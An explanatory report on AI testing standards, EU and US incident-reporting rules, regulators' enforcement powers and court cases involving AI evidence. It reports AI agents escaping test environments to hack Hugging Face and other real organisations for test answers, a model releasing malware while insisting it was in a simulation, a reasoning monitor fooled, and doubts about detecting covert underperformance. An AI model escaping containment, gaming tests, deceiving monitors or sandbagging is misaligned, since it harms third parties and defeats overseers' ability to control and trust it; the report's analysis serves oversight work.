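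Without agreement on which tests to use, companies can choose the ones that suit them. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one. A reader who sees only the favourable result cannot know about the other four tests.

Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that real standards have this problem too. Companies have used standards as marketing, funded the research behind them and filled the committees that write them. Since about the 1980s, small groups of firms have produced standards faster by leaving other interests out. Consensus lets outsiders object, but the membership of JTC 21 suggests that they won't always be present to do so.

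### The risk of freezing immature methods

The main argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to test AI well enough to standardise it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for aeroplanes and cars. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a way to delay regulation. The passage they quote doesn't clearly support that interpretation, since Amodei asks for funding for measurement research so that a testing and auditing regime will work.

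American employment law shows how long an early standard can last. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discriminatory hiring, and federal guidelines issued in 1978 defined how employers should measure it. Under their "four-fifths" rule, a test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold. Just Security praises the guidelines as the kind of combined legal and technical work that AI needs, but adds that they were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind. Nearly fifty years later, no one has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

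Methods for testing AI go out of date much faster than paper tests. Models passed human scores on SuperGLUE within 18 months of its release, and the EU's standards have already been in development for about twice that long. A standard that named benchmarks could be useless by the time the Official Journal listed it. That is much less likely for a standard about what to report, since stating the model version, the safeguards and the number of runs made sense for the models of 2023 and still does.

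The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has mostly taken this approach. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets and metrics, and any risks they can't or won't measure. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. Nobody's legal duties depend on the exact wording of guidance like this, so it can change in months, but developers can also ignore it.

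Government institutes are also trying to find out how far their methods agree. An international network of these institutes began work in November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Such exercises give standards committees evidence they otherwise lack about whether two competent teams following the same instructions get the same answer.

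### How much evidence a rule needs

The argument about timing reflects a more general one about proof. In 2024, researchers including Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Dawn Song called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They argued that scientific understanding of AI's risks was still limited and asked for research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Bommasani was also a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's rules on transparency and copyright.

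In reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Harms that are new or hard to measure also produce less evidence. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

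The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that any particular AI risk is real. People have also demanded more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small.

A simple calculation shows why the two sides can disagree about the same evidence. Suppose a rule costs €20 million a year and would cut the risk of a €100 billion disaster by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster without it is above 0.2%. No experiment could establish such a small probability for an event that has never happened, so anyone who insists on proof that the disaster is likely will reject a rule that may be well worth having. But the €100 billion and the tenth are also guesses, and a large enough guess about the damage would justify almost any rule.

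Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals for regulators include getting developers to document their models and report incidents, and protecting people who raise concerns. This brings them closer to the researchers they are answering, who also wanted more transparency and better ways to detect risks early. The two groups still disagree, mostly about rules that restrict what developers may build or release.

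In the second draft, the Code's drafters invoked the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are still incomplete, but they also preferred to cover risks that developers could assess. Most of what they finally required, such as evaluations, outside testing and reports to the AI Office, produces evidence. These requirements need less prior proof of danger than a ban on releasing a model, because officials can relax them if tests show that the danger is small. That argument works only if the tests can detect a danger that exists, which is why the retreat from measurable standards of rigour matters.

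## What enforcement and incident records show

Before August 2026, EU officials could get more evidence than a developer had published only if the developer agreed to provide it. IAPP reported that OpenAI had given the European Commission access to a new model. Anthropic had turned down a meeting about its Claude Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to require developers to provide such evidence. It began using its powers just after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers.

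### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office's powers come from three articles of the AI Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if the EU's scientific panel issues an alert. Article 93 lets it require a developer to correct a problem or restrict a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

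Officials could use Article 91 to obtain the private version of a risk report, including passages like the one in which Anthropic thought it plausible that its research had more than doubled in speed. Article 92 may be more valuable, because the Office could use it to get evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's score.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's source code and weights, and for the ability to inspect and change its internal state while they use it. Their access can equal or exceed that of the developer's own staff. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they do, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

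In formal proceedings, the Commission can set a deadline for a developer to justify each confidentiality claim and briefly describe each redacted item. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the documents as non-confidential. The descriptions could still be vague, as some were in METR's Anthropic study, and the public may never see them because they are mainly for the parties to a case.

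Legal access is useful only to people who know what to do with it. The Federal Aviation Administration had this problem with the Boeing 747-400. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the office's new powers took effect.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

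Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions mostly concern how a developer produces and handles evidence. For example, the answers might show that an evaluator had too little access to a model, without showing how the model scored.

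Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said some, but not all, developers of the most advanced models had received requests, because the Commission was already in close contact with some companies. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

The public summary of *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), published the same day, combines the two groups. It reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about "safety, security and how they train their models". If Euractiv's account is right, a reader of this summary would greatly overestimate how many developers had to explain their security.

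In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on the Euronews report, says both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It isn't clear whether these were the August requests or later ones. Virkkunen again named no companies, but said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

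According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. If a company answers but the information is inadequate, the Office can move on to its own evaluation under Article 92. A search in early December found no public record of such an evaluation, or of any finding, required measure or fine. That is weak evidence of how the cases are going, because four months is a short time for an investigation and the files are confidential. The Office could be satisfied with the answers or preparing a case.

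### Was the Hugging Face break-in a "serious incident"?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with safeguards off. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

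The duty to report under Article 55 applies only to a "serious incident". The Act's definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers four kinds of result:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The break-in doesn't fit any of these easily. It injured nobody, Hugging Face recovered, and a website that hosts AI models may not be critical infrastructure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that no customer data was stolen, which weakens any argument based on privacy rights. That leaves harm to property, and the Act doesn't define whether compromised servers count or how much harm is serious. The Code of Practice is more helpful because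 it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate category and gives signatories five days to make an initial report.

Commentators also disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

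Bastians and Herbosch seem to be right about the exemption for models not yet on the market. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that it can't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe. But if OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, it might not have had to report the same break-in, even with the same damage. That would be odd, because developers' unreleased models are often more capable than the ones they sell.

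One possible answer is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which a model breaks into a real company. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes a test its developer meant to contain. Some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs changing.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but filed no formal report on another incident, in which its agents allegedly tried in May to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers had made the incident public. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attack.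 Whether this was a serious incident therefore depends on a disputed fact, and OpenAI, which would have to report it if it was, has most of the evidence.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website in May. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), a spokesperson for the Commission says it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this incident. Both could be true if the spokesperson meant the report on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check because the reports are not public.

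### Reporting in California and New York

State laws in California, New York and Illinois use a different term, "critical safety incident", and define it identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

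Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in meets all these conditions. Public accounts don't show whether the models tried to hide what they were doing or just used every means they had. The test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the condition about the test's purpose is probably met. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited damage is far from a catastrophe. Officials would need details of the incident to decide whether it meets the conditions, but the developer has to report it only if it does.

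The table compares the rules in the two states with those in the EU.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Contents | Little more than the date and a short description | Much the same | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
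| Published | A yearly summary, with incidents anonymised and combined | Yearly reports by the new office | No requirement to publish |

New York's law is not yet in force, so its column describes planned requirements. Officials should get a warning sooner under its shorter deadline, but neither state requires much information that would help them understand what happened. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report on the Hugging Face incident would leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how they differed from the versions on sale, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A reader would also want to know most of these conditions for an ordinary test result.

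California's yearly summary will probably contain even less. If only one or two developers report an incident in a year, officials may have to remove most of the details to keep those developers anonymous.

The European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make developers a little more willing to report an incident when they are unsure whether it meets the definition of a serious incident.

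### How Anthropic's account changed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It began on 23 July 2026, found three by the next day, and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave the model access, and it broke into a real organisation's systems. Two of the three victims had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them, and the company had not yet managed to reach the third.

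A longer assessment followed in September. The table shows how much of the first account Anthropic revised.

| | 30 July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3, in 6 test runs | 4, in 7 test runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Two forms of misalignment, in tests wrongly connected to the internet |
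| Why the newest model stopped | It realised that its target was real | It did realise this, but stopping may have been luck |

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, in a set that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

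Dividing incidents by transcripts gives a rate of 1 in 47,000 for July and 1 in 120 million for September. The difference doesn't show that Claude became thousands of times safer, because the July search covered only hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. A regulator's file should not include either rate without a description of what Anthropic searched.

Finding all four known incidents is also only moderate evidence that the search was thorough. A search that missed 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time, assuming each was equally hard to find. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the most worrying incident because it wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. If the Claude model that reviewed the transcripts could make the same mistake,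 it might have missed similar cases.

The change of explanation matters more than the extra incident. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had based them only on what Claude said it believed.

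The new explanation came from experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

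They also restarted the newest model, which had stopped when it realised its target was real. In most reruns it kept attacking. In July, Anthropic had listed this model's decision to stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism", though it had warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. An official who repeated the optimism without the warning would have reported a conclusion that the later experiments undermined.

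In July, Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. In September it reported more specifically that the safeguards against hacking on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three original incidents, while a separate safeguard for autonomous actions would have blocked two. The July statement isn't exactly wrong, but a customer who relied only on the safeguard for autonomous actions would need to know that it would not have blocked all three.

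The count of four incidents for Claude is incomplete. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic left this incident out of the four and plans to assess it separately. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the configuration-error explanation doesn't apply.

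Anthropic attributes the weakness of its first analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A 72-hour deadline would have allowed even less time. Counted from 24 July, it would have fallen on 27 July, the day Anthropic contacted the victims and three days before it published anything. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over, for cases in which a fast report would interfere with handling the incident. For incidents like Anthropic's, the developer should also state in the fuller report which parts of the notice it no longer believes.

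A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed, and it gives the developer no reason to look for them. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Most incidents in the public record are there because a victim noticed, an outsider investigated, or a developer chose to search its own files, which is partly why Anthropic published four. The record is therefore a poor guide to how often such incidents happen or which developer has the most.

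### A test before release that didn't happen

All these records begin with something somebody observed, but Martino Lena describes a case in which an outside test never took place. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the AI Security Institute access to it, although a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators.

The institute had no power to insist on different decisions, and Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both in good faith. Part of the explanation might be that Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents, but it wrote on 31 August that these tests had resumed.

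A missing test affects the evidence differently from a redaction. When Anthropic removed material from METR's study, METR knew what was missing and could warn readers. If the institute doesn't test a model before release, there is no result to redact, and an audit of published documents can show only that no test was reported. Anthropic's own tests may have been thorough, but the company wrote in September that its pre-release checks had failed to warn it of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. An outside team might also have missed the problem, but it would at least have had a chance to find it before release.

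The European Commission might be in a stronger position than the institute because, according to Stan, it can evaluate models before release. But the lawyers Constantin cites think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act, and neither the Commission nor a court has publicly settled the question.

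## What courts do with technical evidence about AI

A court could settle whether the EU's research exemption covers a model that escapes from a test, but only if somebody brings a case that depends on the answer. Judges work from the evidence the parties produce, and they have to decide the case even when the best scientific answer is "probably".

Legal rules affect how a court treats an uncertain finding. Rules on admissibility determine whether the court hears it. The burden of proof determines how sure the court must be, and who loses if it isn't. When a court reviews an authority's decision, the standard of review determines how far judges may question the authority's technical judgement.

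### Whether the court hears the evidence

Expert testimony in US federal courts must meet Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and how widely experts accept it.

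Suppose hackers use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company, and the company sues OpenAI. The company's expert wants to tell the jury that the model broke into the Zero Energy network on all 12 attempts. OpenAI's lawyers would have every reason to find each condition that the headlines left out. They would point out that the AI Security Institute had switched off the cyber safeguards and that nobody was defending the simulated network, whereas the hackers used the public version against a real company.

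The judge has to admit the testimony or exclude it. If the judge excludes it, the jury never hears about a result that shows what the model can do when its safeguards fail. If the judge admits it, the jurors have to work out for themselves how much the safeguards matter.

Much AI safety research would be hard to defend under the Daubert factors. For example, none of the ten alignment papers that Navaie checked cited an independent replication. But judges don't have to require evidence to satisfy every factor, so a careful expert could still get such work admitted.

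Rule 702's reliability requirements apply to witnesses, so they don't cover a machine's output that a party offers without an expert to explain it. A proposed Rule 707, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the same requirements to such output unless it came from "basic scientific instruments". The proposed rule might well cover a safety grade that one language model gave another.

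Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee responsible for evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. A year later the committee declined to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule, in any form, is more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules already handle complex computer analysis.

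### Turning a probability into a verdict

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that each part of the claim is more likely than not to be true (above 50%). Some claims require "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard has no official number, but lawyers often put it at about 75%.

Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Under the ordinary standard of "more likely than not", the developer wins whether the claimant has to prove that the model crossed the threshold or the developer has to prove that it didn't. Under the 75% standard, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Two courts applying that standard could therefore agree about the evidence and still reach opposite results, because they put the burden on different sides. A later reader couldn't learn the 40% figure from either verdict, and could easily misread "the claimant failed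 to prove that the model crossed the threshold" as "the court found that it didn't".

A verdict can also sound more certain than the evidence behind it. A company suing over a hack might have to prove that an AI model gave the hackers real help, that the model's safeguards were defective, and that the defect caused the loss. If the three points are independent and each is 70% likely, the company has proved all of them, although the chance that all three are true is only 34%.

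A damages claim requires far more certainty than a precautionary rule, which can be worth having even when a disaster is very unlikely. A regulator could sensibly act on evidence that would fail badly in a damages case, so a developer's victory in court does little to show that a safety rule is unnecessary.

### When judges review an authority's decision

American judges usually set aside an agency's technical decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". A decision is arbitrary and capricious if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Otherwise, judges ask whether the evidence "permitted the agency to make the decision it did", a phrase that the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes from an older case. If a test result could reasonably support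 either restricting a model or leaving it alone, either decision should survive, so a ruling that upholds one does not confirm that it was scientifically right.

The leading EU case on scientific advice is Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002). Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster, and Denmark feared that resistant bacteria would spread from the animals to people. An EU scientific committee concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, where ministers from the member states meet, banned it anyway, and Pfizer sued.

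The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It reasoned that scientific advisers have expertise but no democratic responsibility, so an institution may depart from their opinion. The institution must then compare its findings with theirs and explain its decision with reasons of at least the same scientific level. It can also rely on the parts of their reasoning that it accepts. An institution can take a preventive measure without proof that the danger is real, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk. The judges looked only for "manifest" errors and did not decide the scientific question themselves.

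This rule protects a graded finding better than a yes-or-no test would. If an EU scientific committee advised that a model was probably safe for six months, provided its safeguards worked, an authority that wanted to restrict the model immediately would have to address both conditions. If the committee said only "low risk", the authority would have little reasoning to answer, and a court would have little to check.

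As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a developer challenging an AI Office decision on a general-purpose model, so the EU courts have not yet reviewed one. If the Commission imposes a fine, the AI Act lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase it, which gives judges more freedom than they have when they look only for manifest errors.

### Warnings attached to a risk score

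In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered whether a sentencing judge could use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. COMPAS had rated Eric Loomis high-risk, and the company that made it treated its method of weighing factors as a trade secret.

The court knew that a New York study had found the score's accuracy satisfactory and that other researchers had questioned its reliability and its treatment of minority defendants. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Her colleagues had refused to let the company that developed COMPAS file a brief that might have helped.

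The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to include five written warnings:

- the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate minority offenders as higher-risk disproportionately often;
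- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers designed it for decisions after sentencing.

These warnings give the judge important conditions along with the score, including its comparison group and intended use. None contains a number, however, so a judge would know that the score might be less accurate in Wisconsin but not whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. The wording is also the same for every defendant, so a judge who has read it many times may stop noticing it.

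### Anthropic and the Department of War

In recent litigation over Anthropic's Claude, two courts ruled on much the same technical evidence. In February 2026 the company refused to let the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in the two courts.

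Anthropic claimed that Claude wasn't reliable enough for these two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that this judgement came from training and testing. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued in March, Judge Lin declined to decide what uses of Claude were safe, calling this a public policy question. Lin's final order of 27 August likewise describes the safety claim as Anthropic's belief and gives no test scores or error rates to support it. The judge didn't need them to decide a free speech claim, because the First Amendment protects Anthropic's right to express that view whether or not it is correct. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Claude is unsafe for autonomous weapons.

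The department's safety claim came in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The memo is dated 2 March, one business day after Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Under the department's rules, the assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence.

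Anthropic answered with a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy said that once the department has deployed a Claude model, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. The department produced no contrary evidence. Michael repeated the claim about interference during operations in a statement of 17 March, then omitted it from another a week later. By the summer, the department's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

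This was a success for the legal process. Anthropic didn't see the reasons for its designation until it sued, and the department gave up its most alarming technical claim soon after having to defend it. The department also filed its whole administrative record publicly, so outsiders can compare the memo with the later arguments.

Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally consider only the material the agency had when it made the decision. Lin therefore admitted Ramasamy's statement as background about the technology and as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext, but not to decide whether the designation was correct or wise. This restriction did not apply to the constitutional claims. Readers who quote the ruling's description of Claude should know that the order used the same evidence for different purposes in different parts.

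Some of the technical findings are also weaker than they sound. The Northern District of California relied on "unrebutted" evidence that the department tested Claude thoroughly, and noted that the department offered nothing to counter the view that this testing would find vulnerabilities. "Unrebutted" means only that the other side didn't produce contrary evidence, and it may have many reasons for not doing so. Researchers are less confident about such tests. OpenAI, for example, concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if it covertly underperformed. That conclusion concerns a different model and a different kind of deception, but it is a good reason not to cite the ruling as evidence that pre-deployment testing can find hidden flaws.

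### Two accounts of the same events

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding the designation unlawful and arbitrary. Less than a month later, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the department on the designation under the other law, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The table compares Lin's order with the introduction to the appeal court's opinion, assuming that both describe the same incidents.

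| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Refused requests | A health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Claude's restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once |
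| Overseas military operation | An Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection | A dispute over the contract left the department unsure that Claude would perform |
| Evidence for the designation | No "articulable basis" to suspect sabotage | "Ample support" |

The different definitions may explain the opposite results. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage, but it is at least a "person", and restrictions built into its model might count as manipulation. Both rulings could therefore be correct, and the disagreement doesn't show which court was more deferential. But the D.C. Circuit judges were clearly reluctant to intervene. When they refused Anthropic emergency relief in April, they cited the risk of a court managing the department's access to AI during a war.

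The refused requests show why it matters which version of a model a court is discussing. The health agency used the commercial Claude, whose safeguards can intervene in a conversation. The military used Claude Gov, which has a monitor that records risk scores but can't change what the model does, so the refusals are weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation. They are still relevant because Anthropic also trains restrictions into its models, and some of its protections exist in both versions.

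The two courts also differed in how they treated the fact that nobody fully understands how these models work. Lin noted the department's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this uncertainty couldn't justify singling out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the appeal hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, was enough to justify doing so. Lin was comparing Claude with its competitors, while these judges seemed more concerned with whether the department could rely on it. A ruling that doesn't compare models can make a risk they all share look specific to one of them.

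Others began rewording the court's opinion almost at once. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary that lawyers and journalists may read instead of the opinion, states that the dissenting judge thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary has almost certainly left out a "not". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending as of November.

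### A trial about safety that ended on a deadline

Judges decided both Anthropic cases without a trial. According to Lawfare, both sides in California agreed to let Lin rule on the written record, so no lawyer cross-examined Michael or Ramasamy at trial. A lawyer might have asked Ramasamy how often the department's tests miss a problem, or Michael who had told him that Anthropic could disable Claude.

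Witnesses in Musk v. OpenAI were cross-examined, but mostly not about technical evidence. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused the company of enriching investors at its nonprofit's expense. CTV News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he also accused it of failing to prioritise AI safety. During 11 days of testimony and arguments, lawyers on each side repeatedly attacked the honesty of the other side's leader. Cross-examination is good at exposing a witness who has changed their story, but unless the lawyer has expert help, it is less suited to finding out whether a safety test measures what its designers think it does.

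According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The jury never reached the safety allegation, so it is neither proved nor refuted. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes such a verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". Someone who reads only that OpenAI won could easily think the court had examined its safety record and approved of it.

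These cases are too few and too unusual to show how courts generally treat AI evidence. One set arose from a public quarrel with the government, and the other from one between co-founders. Companies can also settle cases they expect to lose, often on confidential terms, so the disputes with the most damaging evidence may never produce a ruling.

Courts can nevertheless order companies to disclose documents, a power that others lack. When Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted study on behalf of a parliamentary committee, the company refused. A claimant in a lawsuit can ask a judge to order the disclosure of relevant documents, and the judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. The public may still see only a redacted version, but the claimant's experts can check the original.

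That power could matter more in cases about physical harm. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. To decide a claim like this, a court may have to find out how well the safeguards on a particular version of the model worked in long conversations with a vulnerable user. OpenAI holds most of the records that could show this.

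## Safety cases and other formats that keep reasons attached to results

Cross-examination can make a witness explain why a test result supports a conclusion, but it usually happens after something has gone wrong. A developer gives that explanation in advance in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The railways, the offshore oil industry, military aviation and healthcare later adopted them too.

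### A safety case for one claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as material that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. A good safety case also states its untested assumptions.

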